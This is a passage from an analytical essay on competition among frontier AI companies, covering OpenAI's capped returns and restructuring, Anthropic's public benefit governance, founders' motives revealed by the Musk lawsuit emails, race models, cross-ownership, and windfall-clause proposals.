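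The cap on returns came close to writing the abundance argument into a contract. Suppose A's original 0.5 in Drexler's example is an investment with returns capped at 100 times, so A can receive at most 50. If the total grows 10-fold, neither a secure half nor 90 percent reaches the cap, so an actor with linear value still tries for 90 percent when the chance of failure is below 47 percent. If the total grows 100-fold or more, a secure half already pays A the full 50. Winning 90 percent would add nothing, so A shouldn't accept any risk of failure to get it. The cap gives investors with linear value a point at which they have enough, which diversified shareholders otherwise lack.

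OpenAI's cap on investors' returns did not remove the reason to win, because gains above the limit would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. A charity with unlimited good uses for money may also value every dollar equally. Press reports in 2023 said that OpenAI had agreed to let the cap rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the original investment would reach 1,000 times in under 13 years.

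Investors then made removing OpenAI's cap on returns a condition of their money. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not change its structure within two years. SoftBank reserved the right to cut a planned $40 billion investment to $20 billion if the change had not happened by the end of 2025. In May 2025, chief executive Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would replace the cap with ordinary shares. He wrote to employees that the cap had made sense when a single effort seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. He also wrote that the work would need hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI completed the change that October, becoming a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit received about 26 percent of the shares.

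Altman's explanation is puzzling because a cap of 100 times takes money from investors only if the company does spectacularly well, which is less likely in a market with many strong competitors. If investors expected such a market, keeping the cap should have cost them little. Their insistence on removing it suggests that they valued the chance of an enormous win. Alternatively, they may have objected to the lower caps on later rounds, which could have taken effect after a more ordinary success, and simple shares are also easier to sell to the public.

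Lenders accept a limit on their returns, but borrowers have to repay them before shareholders get anything. OpenAI asked its investors to accept limited returns while taking a shareholder's risk. It could do this when it needed millions, or a few billion, from people who liked its mission. This would be much harder for a company that has to raise tens of billions at a time while its rivals offer unlimited returns.

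### What directors may do

OpenAI and Anthropic are now public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance profit against a public purpose. Delaware law also requires each company to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how well it has served that purpose. A court will normally accept how the directors balance the two if they were well informed, had no personal interest in the decision and did not reach a result that no sensible person would approve.

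The law doesn't set how much profit directors should give up, or require them to give up any in a particular case. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against other goals, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. People harmed by the company's AI can't sue on this ground, though they may have other claims. So if directors gave up safety to earn more, the only people who could sue them on this ground would be shareholders, who gain from higher earnings.

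Being a public benefit corporation makes the most difference when someone offers to buy the company. In Ortutay's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought it was worth that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused. Little is known about how this works at scale, because the listed companies that have adopted the form, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are far smaller.

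Anthropic told investors that it had lost revenue by barring customers from using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). After Anthropic refused to lift these limits in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reported that Anthropic won most of its case against the government in August, but that an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's decision in September. Anthropic warned that the dispute could also make other customers delay or abandon purchases.

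That is a real cost, but Anthropic could afford it because its revenue still grew by nearly half in the third quarter. It has also pledged at least 5 percent of its stock, worth about $75 billion at the offer price, to a public benefit fund. That share stays at 5 percent however well the company does, whereas the nonprofit's share under OpenAI's cap would have grown as the company succeeded.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". She asked whether companies would loosen their models' safeguards if competitors, including makers of free Chinese models, offered customers whatever they wanted. A trust chooses some of Anthropic's directors to guard against this, but Ortutay explained that it can appoint only three of the seven on its own, and that the founders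 are likely to have a say over the deciding seat. Gadinis said the trustees can't control everyday decisions and might be unable to remove a majority of the board.

Few companies have had such guardians, and their record is poor. Fortune (2026), reporting on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, counted only three companies that had ever given anyone the power to put a mission ahead of investors. The paper's title refers to Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, which kept an independent board to protect its social mission when Unilever bought it in 2000. In 2021 the board decided to end sales in the Israeli-occupied territories, but the next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling there.

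OpenAI is the second example. Its nonprofit board used its legal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff, who were about to sell some of their shares at a high price, threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. Staff may have been loyal to Altman as well as worried about their money. Either way, the board's power was of little use once the people who made the company valuable were ready to leave. Fried argues that OpenAI's new structure has not solved the underlying problem. Anthropic, the third company, has not yet faced a test of this kind.

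### Why investors might accept less

Investors would lose from a disaster too, and those who own shares in many companies have a selfish reason to pay for caution. An investor with $1 million in shares might have $20,000 of it in Anthropic. If a long safety delay cut Anthropic's value by 10 percent, this investor would lose $2,000, or 0.2 percent of the total. On money alone, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of losing everything in a disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Someone with all their money in Anthropic who valued every dollar equally would need a reduction of more than 10 points.

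Investors have also accepted some restraint. They paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first planned to ask, even though they knew about the Pentagon dispute and it had warned them that safety measures could slow its progress compared with less careful rivals. Before the sale, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less because of the company's public purpose. Any such discount was too small to see among the valuation changes of hundreds of billions of dollars that followed news about finances and the wider market.

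This shows less tolerance than it might seem to. Lukas Muehlbauer, an analyst at the research firm IPOX, told the Korea Times that some buyers may simply not have wanted to miss a rare chance to own part of a leading AI company. The buyers also accepted a risk of slower progress, which is different from watching a rival overtake the company while it waits. OpenAI's later listing date has not lost its investors money, at least on paper, so their patience with it is little evidence of how they would react to a long delay in releasing its best model.

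Most shareholders also could not force Anthropic to change course, since the founders hold a majority of the votes. That protects management from investors' pressure, whether they want higher returns or more caution. Investors' main influence is their power to refuse new money. A company with years of cash can disappoint them, but one that must raise $20 billion every few months has much less freedom to do so, whatever its founding documents allow.

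Even a diversified investor has less reason to favor caution if only one company delays. Suppose a delay would cut the risk by 0.5 points if every company joined, but by only 0.1 points if rivals carried on. The investor with $20,000 in Anthropic should then oppose a delay by Anthropic alone. If AI shares made up less than 5 percent of the portfolio, the same investor should support an industry-wide delay, even one that cost every AI company a tenth of its value. Anthropic has taken much the same position. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as a promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but to slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

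## Would a share of the wealth satisfy the founders?

Founders who hold most of a company's votes can settle for less than their investors hoped to earn. Some founders want to be rich, and a share of much greater wealth would satisfy them. Others want to pay for a huge project, such as a city on Mars, or to decide how people build and govern AI, and it is less clear that a share would satisfy them.

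Some of the best evidence about these motives comes from a lawsuit. Elon Musk founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others, and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and the company, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The court therefore never decided whose account of the founders' motives was right, but the case made many of their private emails public. These are better evidence than the testimony because the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit.

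### Money

Neither Brockman nor Altman seems to need more money to keep working. In 2017 Brockman wrote in his diary, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that his stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion, according to Cyprus Mail's *Musk wanted 80 billion to colonise Mars* (2026), and he is still the company's president. Altman has repeatedly said he has no direct stake, though he confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

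The prospect of wealth did, for a time, make two of OpenAI's founders willing to settle. In 2017 OpenAI's leaders decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power and began negotiating over a for-profit company. Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted terms that gave Musk control. On September 20 they explained their change of mind in an email to Musk and Altman, which OpenAI (2024) later published. They admitted that they had let the thought of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They hadn't pushed on control because "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?"

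This is much what Drexler would expect, since a good share of a large sum had persuaded two of the founders to stop arguing. They came to see that as a mistake because the argument was about who would control AGI.

### Projects that can use any amount

OpenAI wrote that Musk told his co-founders he didn't care about equity for himself but needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Brockman gave similar testimony. Both are Musk's opponents, but his interest in Mars is not in doubt. In January 2026 the board of SpaceX, his rocket company, agreed to award him 200 million shares with extra votes if the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and it establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars.

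Abundance can satisfy someone whose project has a fixed price. In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, so a little under 10 percent of it would have covered the $80 billion. In 2017 Musk had insisted on 50 to 60 percent, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between. If he had wanted the shares only for Mars, and had known what they would be worth, he could have settled for far fewer. (Later investors would have diluted his stake, so he would have needed to start with more than 10 percent.)

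But Musk did not foresee that expansion, and foreseeing it is one of Drexler's conditions. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That December he put its chance of being relevant compared with Google at zero unless it changed dramatically, and told it to raise billions a year or give up. OpenAI did change, and has since raised more than $100 billion.

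The cost of a project can also grow with the money available. A Mars colony of a million people would probably cost much more than $80 billion, and a founder who wants to settle as many people as possible there, or to fund as much science as possible, could always use more money. Such a founder values money almost linearly, so in Drexler's example the highest risk they would accept would be closer to 44 percent than to 8 percent.

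### Control

Musk wrote during the 2017 talks that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract to that effect, Bloomberg Government reported. Altman said that when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died, Musk replied that he hadn't thought about it much but that perhaps he should pass it to his children.

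Musk was OpenAI's biggest donor and thought his share should reflect that. He testified that he began to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman during these talks. At the trial he presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

In the September email, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that, to work with him, they would give up equity and personal control and make themselves easy to fire. They would not accept a structure that could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control. They pointed out that he also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals.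 Musk replied within ten minutes that he had had enough, and the talks ended.

All four founders could have expected to become very rich if the company succeeded. They failed to agree because control, unlike money, often can't be divided in whatever proportion people choose. A founder with 49.9 percent of the votes may be almost as rich as one with 50.1 percent but loses every vote on which the two disagree.

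Control can be partly divided. Musk proposed a board that would grow to about 16 people, on which he would have 25 percent influence, his "min comfort level". He also proposed that adding or removing a director should require the agreement of all but one of the others. His appointees, four of the 16, could therefore have blocked any change to the board. Rules like this can divide veto power, but someone still has to decide whether to train a more powerful system and what it may do.

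The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring* compares a single successful AGI project to the ring in Tolkien's novels that could give its owner power over the rest of the world. It is deliberately one-sided, but grants that having many projects may make it harder to agree on safety standards. Altman used the same image in April 2026, after an alleged arson attack on his home. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes him as writing that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", by which he meant the philosophy of "being the one to control AGI". He proposed sharing the technology and called for democratic decisions about it. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against a California bill to set safety standards for frontier companies.

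Drexler's formula can be extended to a founder who wants control as well as money. Suppose winning 90 percent of the total also brings control of AI, and the founder values that control as much as a tenfold or thousandfold increase in wealth.

| Growth of the total | No value on control: bid if the chance of failure is below | Control worth a tenfold rise in wealth | Control worth a thousandfold rise in wealth |
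|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 59% | 88% | 95% |
| 10-fold | 20% | 56% | 76% |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 29% | 52% |

Abundance still makes founders who value control more careful, because they also care about the fortune they would lose. But after a thousandfold expansion, a founder who values control as much as a tenfold rise in wealth would accept nearly four times as much risk as one who doesn't value it at all. Founders also have less reason to be careful if they would keep a good part of the fortune after losing. If the loser kept a tenth of the new total, a founder who valued control this much would bid for it whenever the chance of failure was below 64 percent, however large the expansion.

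### How distrust created new companies

OpenAI exists because its founders did not trust Google. *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on the forum LessWrong, includes a May 2015 email in which Altman told Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, so he would rather "someone other than Google" got there first. Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading AI company. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Two months later he wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and not controlled by any one company or person, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI."

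Musk also gave a more personal reason in a television interview with Tucker Carlson, saying that Larry Page, Google's co-founder and once a close friend of his, had not taken AI safety seriously enough.

The founders were less clear about who should decide instead. In June 2015 Altman suggested that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was unclear what that meant, five people, including Altman and Musk, would decide. Two years later, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, could become a dictator. For the same reason, they wrote, it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become one.

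According to OpenAI, Musk said when he left the company that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one. He started xAI in March 2023 and told Carlson the next month that he wanted to offer a third option besides Google and OpenAI, which he accused of training its AI to lie. OpenAI attributes his rivalry to envy of its success.

Anthropic also came out of OpenAI. Dario Amodei led research there until the end of 2020, when he left with several colleagues to found Anthropic. He said in a 2024 interview that arguing with someone else's vision is unproductive, and that it is better to take people you trust and pursue your own. Anthropic writes in its published principles for Claude that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused companies at the frontier than to leave it to others. Altman made almost the same argument about Google in 2015.

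Mark Zuckerberg has also said that he doesn't want to depend on another AI company. In a 2024 letter explaining why Meta gave its models away, he recalled how Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and wrote that Meta must not be locked into a competitor's AI. In a 2025 essay, he criticized others in the industry who wanted to direct superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, centrally while everyone else lived on a share of what it produced. He was rejecting something close to what the abundance argument offers the loser. In September 2025, he also said that wasting a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that the risk of moving too slowly was greater.

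The founders may have needed little reason to distrust one another. A reader of the email archive argued that without his story about Page, Musk would have found some other criticism, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing and believe they can do it better than anyone else. On that view, reassurance about a rival's safety work would have changed nothing. It would also explain why people who distrusted the leader kept founding companies instead of joining somebody else's. But a founder who sincerely thought every existing company was reckless would also have started a new one.

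Either way, the result was more rivals. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leading team is less cautious when there are more teams and when the teams are more hostile to each other, and the size of the prize makes no difference. A founder who thinks a rival's victory would be a catastrophe won't change their mind because the rival would share the wealth.

### What Anthropic's founders give up and keep

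In a January 2026 essay on AI's dangers, including concentrated power and wealth, Amodei wrote that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders had committed to giving away 80 percent of their wealth (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company was matching.

At the offer price, the founders' holding was worth about $150 billion. If they own equal parts, the pledge would reduce each founder's stake from about $21 billion to about $4 billion. A founder who began with $1 million and has logarithmic utility would lose only about a sixth of their gain in utility. The pledge is therefore good evidence that personal wealth has diminishing returns for the founders, or at least that they think so, but making it doesn't require unusual selflessness.

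A pledge may also go unfulfilled. In 2015 Musk told OpenAI to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and promised to cover whatever others didn't. He gave about $38 million before the founders fell out. Anthropic's founders still have most of their wealth in the company's stock.

A pledge to give away wealth could make founders more willing to gamble with the company. A few billion dollars may well satisfy founders who want the money for themselves, but those who intend to give $17 billion to causes that could always use more have a reason to want $34 billion. Abundance would weaken this effect for some causes, because a much richer world would need less help with poverty or vaccines, but not for a founder trying to fund as much research as possible.

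The founders have kept their 50.1 percent of the votes through a single share with no claim on profits. In its filing, Anthropic calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", KSL reported. They can use these votes in elections for the directors whom Anthropic's trust does not choose. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq's rules allow this because Anthropic counts as a controlled company.

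Giving away money while keeping votes suggests that the founders care more about directing the company than about owning its profits, but it does not show why. They might want to protect a mission from investors, or they might want power and already have enough money. The arrangement may also be good for business. Kahn noted that Amodei's essay was partly marketing, since Anthropic's reputation for safety helps it sell to large companies, though he did not think this made Amodei insincere. The votes also help the founders financially by protecting a stake worth $150 billion from decisions they dislike.

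The limits that founders accept on their control are better evidence of their motives than the pledge. In 2017, by Altman's account, Musk would not sign a limit on his control. Anthropic's founders agreed to a trust with no financial interest in the company, although outside lawyers doubt how much it can do. According to KSL, their special share also disappears once most of them have left, so they have at least planned to give up control eventually. But Amodei predicted in January 2026 that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years. If he is right, Anthropic's founders will still have their votes when the most important decisions are made.

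Whichever motive is stronger, the founders would not give up these votes for a larger share of the profits, because they have already said that they will give most of their money away.

### Could founders trade?

Two people who want different things can often both do better by trading. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies how to make the long-term future go well, gives the example of two people who each control a galaxy. One cares about pleasure and the other about freedom. If the first makes the people in their galaxy somewhat freer and the second makes the people in theirs somewhat happier, each giving up little of what they care about most, both get more of what they want than if they had ignored each other.

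With only two people who value everything linearly, each would get only about twice what they would get from a galaxy of their own, even if both galaxies satisfied both people almost perfectly. But doubling is enough to change the decision to race. Suppose two founders have equal chances of winning everything, and the loser gets nothing. Racing gives each founder, on average, half of what they would get from total control. If a shared future gave each of them 80 percent, a founder should race only if their chance of winning were above 80 percent. Both founders might believe their chance is that high, but at most one could be right.

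Forethought expects larger gains when people also share some aim, even if they hold it weakly. Many people would like to end poverty or cruelty to animals, but not enough to pay for it alone. Forethought calls such things moral public goods, because everyone who cares about them benefits when anyone pays.

In the paper's main example, 10 billion people have $10,000 each, which they can spend on basic needs, on projects that only they value, or on a shared good that everyone values a little. Without an agreement, each person spends $400 on basic needs and $9,600 on their own project. If they can make a binding agreement, each spends $100 on basic needs and $9,900 on the shared good. A dollar spent on the shared good is worth far less to the spender than a dollar spent on their own project, but each person also benefits from everyone else's contributions. By the example's measure of value,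 everyone ends up almost twice as well off. A single ruler with all the money would spend $400 on basic needs and all the rest on a personal project.

Pooling money for a shared project helps less with a handful of founders than with a large population. Suppose each of five founders values a dollar spent on their own project ten times as much as a dollar spent on a shared one. If all five move a dollar to the shared project, each gets half the value they gave up, so none of them should agree. If 1,000 people with the same preferences did this, each would get a hundred times the value they gave up. Forethought therefore recommends spreading power widely, as long as there is still some way to make everyone contribute.

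The example depends on people valuing both kinds of goods linearly. Forethought acknowledges that today's behaviour also fits a model in which people spend a fixed fraction of their money on each kind. Under that model, an agreement would not make them spend more on shared aims. Forethought also has not found an easy way to prevent free-riding. Each person would prefer everyone else to pay while they carry on with their own project, which is why governments usually fund public goods through taxes.

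Amodei's essay calls for such taxes, perhaps aimed at AI companies' unusually large profits. He told other billionaires that if they didn't support a good version, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". This is a form of the abundance argument, in which the rich give up part of their fortune to keep the rest safe.

There is also a moral case for compromise. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, considers whether people with the right moral views could get most of what matters by trading with everyone else. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason why people with the right views would be more likely to win a contest of force. A founder who races because a rival has bad values is betting that they are an exception. But MacAskill sees threats as a problem for trade, since people can demand concessions for not doing what others hate.

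Trade between the founders' companies is already common. Anthropic, for example, rents chips from Musk's SpaceX, although their founders have very different aims. But Anthropic can stop paying if the chips don't arrive, while a founder who agreed to give up a lead in AI might have no such remedy if the other side broke the deal.

The abundance argument depends heavily on this kind of trust. In the 1,000-fold example with logarithmic value, A may fear that a rival will break the agreement and take everything, leaving A with what it had at the start. If there is no chance of that, A should bid for 90 percent when the bid's chance of failure is below 8 percent. That limit rises to 26 percent if the chance of a broken agreement is one in five, and to 54 percent if it is one in two. A larger total does little to help, because A loses the whole gain if the rival breaks the agreement.

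The OpenAI founders might have reached an agreement in 2017 if Musk could have assured the others that he would give up control. All of them said no one should control AGI alone, and Musk said he would give up his control before long. But Sutskever and Brockman feared he would choose to keep it as the company got closer to AGI. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would matter more than any individual.

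## Can companies share the gains more easily than states?

Companies can share gains in ways that rival states can't. They can buy shares in each other, merge, or sign a contract that a court will enforce. States can sign treaties, but no court can make a powerful state keep one. In Drexler's example, a one in five chance of a broken agreement raises the highest risk worth taking from 8 percent to 26 percent, so rivals who can rely on a court should find it easier to settle.

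But courts often refuse to enforce an agreement between companies to compete less, and they can punish the companies for making it. By contrast, the oil-exporting countries in OPEC openly agree on how much oil to produce, and when an American trade union sued them over it, US courts dismissed the case. But OPEC's members have often produced more than they promised, and no court can stop them.

### Who owns what

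Several large technology companies own parts of OpenAI, Anthropic or both. Microsoft owns roughly 27 percent of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, though that figure may be out of date because OpenAI has been selling new shares. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and could own 23.6 percent if it converted all its loans to the company into shares, Lichtenberg reported. Venture capital funds also hold large stakes. Sequoia Capital has invested $3 billion in Anthropic and Coatue Management $4.75 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

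| Investor | In OpenAI | In Anthropic | Other role in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Roughly 27% | Bought shares in November 2026 | Builds its own models and sells Claude through its cloud |
| Amazon | $50 billion investment announced in February 2026 | 14.6%, without votes | Builds the Nova models and rents out chips |
| Google | None known | 13.4%, without votes | Builds the Gemini models and rents out chips |
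| Nvidia | Shareholder since 2024 | Bought shares in November 2026 | Sells chips to most of the industry |
| Sequoia Capital | Shareholder since 2021 | $3 billion invested | None |

Nvidia and Sequoia have also backed xAI. But OpenAI and Anthropic own no part of each other, and most of the stakes are held by older companies in younger ones. Google is the main link between the frontier companies, since it owns part of Anthropic and invested in SpaceX, now xAI's parent, in 2015. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, calls the technology companies' stakes "clear hedges" on their own AI work. If Claude beats Gemini, Google can still benefit through its stake in Anthropic.

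### What a stake in a rival does to a race

In the simple contest, two companies competing for a prize of 100 that only the winner receives spend 25 each. Suppose that before the race their owners swap a quarter of their shares, so that each group owns 75 percent of its own company and 25 percent of the other. Winning now brings a group 75 and losing brings it 25, so the gap between them falls from 100 to 50. But the group also pays only 75 cents of each dollar that its own company spends. If the companies spend x and y, the first group's expected payoff is

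0.75 × (100x / (x + y) − x) + 0.25 × (100y / (x + y) − y).

As in the simple contest, its company should stop spending when another dollar would no longer pay for itself. Here, that happens when 50y / (x + y)² = 0.75. Each company then spends 16.7, a sixth of the prize instead of a quarter.

If each group swaps a share s, spending falls to (1 − 2s) / (1 − s) of what it was. Enmity in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model falls by the same proportion, because it measures how much less a company values a rival's victory than its own. After a 25 percent swap, a rival's victory is worth a third as much to a company as its own, so enmity falls from 1 to 2/3.

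| Share of the rival that each group owns | Spending by each company, for a prize of 100 | Chance of disaster if the leader's head start is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 90% |
| 10% | 22 | 89% |
| 25% | 17 | 85% |
| 40% | 8 | 70% |
| 45% | 5 | 45% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

A moderate share swap between the owners of two rival companies saves a good deal of money but makes a close race only slightly safer. Most of the safety gain comes when the two groups of owners hold nearly equal parts of both companies, which is close to a merger.

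The saving also depends on whom the managers serve. If the companies hold the shares themselves, and each company's managers try to maximise the value of everything it owns, the managers count their own company's costs in full, so spending falls only to 18.75.

Google owns part of Anthropic, but Anthropic owns no part of Google, so the effect is smaller still. If these were the only two companies in the contest, Google would lose 13.4 cents through its stake for every dollar it took from Anthropic, and would spend 21.5 instead of 25. Anthropic would still spend 24.9. Total spending would fall by about 7 percent.

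That calculation treats Anthropic's ability to pay as given, but Anthropic got much of its money from these investors. Amazon and Google have together put in roughly $51 billion, according to Lichtenberg's figures. Suppose that without such backing Anthropic could have spent only 5. Google would then have spent about 17, for a total of 22, less than half of the 46 they spend when Google owns a stake and Anthropic has plenty of money. So the investment may have done far more to create a strong competitor than to soften competition.

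Google and Amazon also earn money from Anthropic's spending. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, however much computing power it uses. An investor that is also a supplier has little reason to want AI companies to spend less on competing. Suppose a chip company owns 5 percent of each of two rivals and keeps 50 cents of every dollar they spend on its chips. If the rivals together spend another $100 on those chips trying to beat each other, the chip company loses $5 as a shareholder and gains $50 as a seller.

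Anthropic's suppliers, Amazon and Google, have a reason to want it to do well. In 2025 they kept about 16 cents of each dollar that customers spent on Claude through their clouds, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). But they might favour their own models, and Anthropic warned investors that they can see its prices and commercial terms. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep a safe pace only if they can see the models their rivals are developing, and a price list doesn't show those.

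### Owners without votes

A non-voting stake in Anthropic can still give Google a reason to compete less hard with Anthropic, because Google's own managers can act on the stake. Votes matter for whether Anthropic competes less hard with Google. Anthropic designed its non-voting shares for what it calls "strategic business partners", and the shares generally gain votes only when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

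A fund that owns parts of several rivals runs none of them, so it can soften competition only through their managers. Economists call such holdings common ownership, and they have argued for years about whether it has any effect on competition.

José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu produced the best-known evidence in a 2018 study of US airlines. The same few fund managers, such as BlackRock and Vanguard, held large stakes in most of the big carriers. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu found that fares rose on routes where common ownership rose, and estimated that average fares were 3 to 7 percent higher than they would have been with separate owners. Something else might have raised both fares and common ownership, so they also looked at BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays' fund business. That deal changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares, and they still found an effect.

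Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reached the opposite conclusion in 2022. They focused on the measure of common ownership, which depends on the airlines' market shares as well as on who owns them. If two airlines have the same owners, the measure is 0.5 on a route they split evenly but 0.18 on a route they split 90 to 10. They found that the link between this measure and fares came from market shares, not ownership. Their results also depended on how they treated shareholders of bankrupt airlines, who lose control while a court supervises the company.

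Even if the airline result is right, it is unclear how fund managers would bring it about. They could do so without telling airlines to raise fares, by not pressing them to take each other's customers. That would be a weak influence on companies with founders as determined as those in AI. Zuckerberg, Musk and Anthropic's co-founders all hold most of the votes in their companies, so a fund that owned shares in all of them could do little except sell. The airline study also supports at most a 3 to 7 percent change in prices, which is far from ending a race.

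### How Uber and Didi stopped fighting

Uber ended an expensive fight in China by leaving the market in return for a stake in its main competitor, Didi Chuxing. Uber had started operating in Chinese cities in 2014, and Didi was formed in 2015 when two Chinese ride-hailing companies merged. Both sides paid bonuses to drivers and gave discounts to passengers, and both lost money. Early in 2016 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said the company was losing $1 billion a year in China.

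On August 1, 2016, Didi agreed to take over Uber's Chinese business. In return, Uber received a 17.7 percent economic interest in the combined company but 5.9 percent of the votes, and Didi invested $1 billion in Uber. Press reports valued the combined company at about $35 billion, so Uber's share was worth about $6 billion, or roughly six years of its losses in China. Each company's chief executive joined the other's board.

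Several things made a settlement easier. Uber was behind, so it was giving up only a small chance of winning the market. Days earlier, the Chinese government had published rules that banned fares below cost, threatening both companies' main way of competing. Some investors owned shares in both companies and had reportedly been urging a truce. The companies were also not competing for anything like control of AGI.

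Uber's choice resembles A's in Drexler's example, because Uber took a secure share over a risky bid for the whole market. But the market had been growing quickly for years while the two companies fought, and Uber settled when the fight had become too expensive, so abundance doesn't explain the timing.

Passengers seem to have paid for part of the companies' gains from ending their rivalry. Many complained that fares went up after the deal, and China's commerce ministry opened an inquiry because the companies had not asked for its approval. The evidence is better for a similar deal in 2018, when Uber sold its South-East Asian business to a local rival, Grab, for a 27.5 percent stake in Grab. Singapore's competition regulator found that fares there, after discounts, rose by 10 to 15 percent, and it fined both companies.

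The truce between Uber and Didi applied only in China and only to those two companies. In 2018 Didi bought 99, a Brazilian company that competed with Uber, and the Chinese delivery company Meituan entered ride-hailing in Shanghai with new subsidies. Uber also had profitable cities elsewhere to rely on, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have no other business that would survive if they pulled back from frontier AI.

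### Three proposals for AI companies

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, under which an AI company would promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. The rates would rise in steps, like income tax, as the company's profits grew as a share of world output. In one illustration, the company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent, 20 percent on profits between 1 and 10 percent, and 50 percent on anything above that.

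World output is about $115 trillion, so under the promise a company with $2 trillion in annual profit would pay about $180 billion. A company with $97 billion, the profit Anthropic might need in five years to justify its share price, would pay nothing. The promise therefore costs today's investors little unless the company succeeds on a scale few of them expect.

A windfall clause could also make racing less attractive. If the winner of a contest for 1,000 has to give away half, and the loser gets nothing, each company spends 125 instead of 250. The effect is stronger if the companies care about where the donations go. Suppose two companies value the good causes as much as their own profits. Each then gets half as much from the rival's victory as from its own, so enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. With a head start of 0.1, the leader could double its safety level from 0.1 to 0.2, though disaster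 would still be more likely than not. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* uses a similar model, in which companies benefit from signing in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous.

The main weakness is that the promise matters only after one company has won, when that company has the most to gain from getting out of it. Agreeing is easier beforehand, while nobody knows who will win. OpenAI dropped a similar commitment, its cap on investors' returns, before reaching the cap. A winner could also stay below the threshold by spending its income on more computing power instead of reporting it as profit. And giving the money to charity does not reassure a rival founder who fears what the winner will do with the technology.

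OpenAI's 2018 charter addresses that fear more directly. In it, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. One example of a trigger in the charter is a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. The specifics would be settled in case-by-case agreements.

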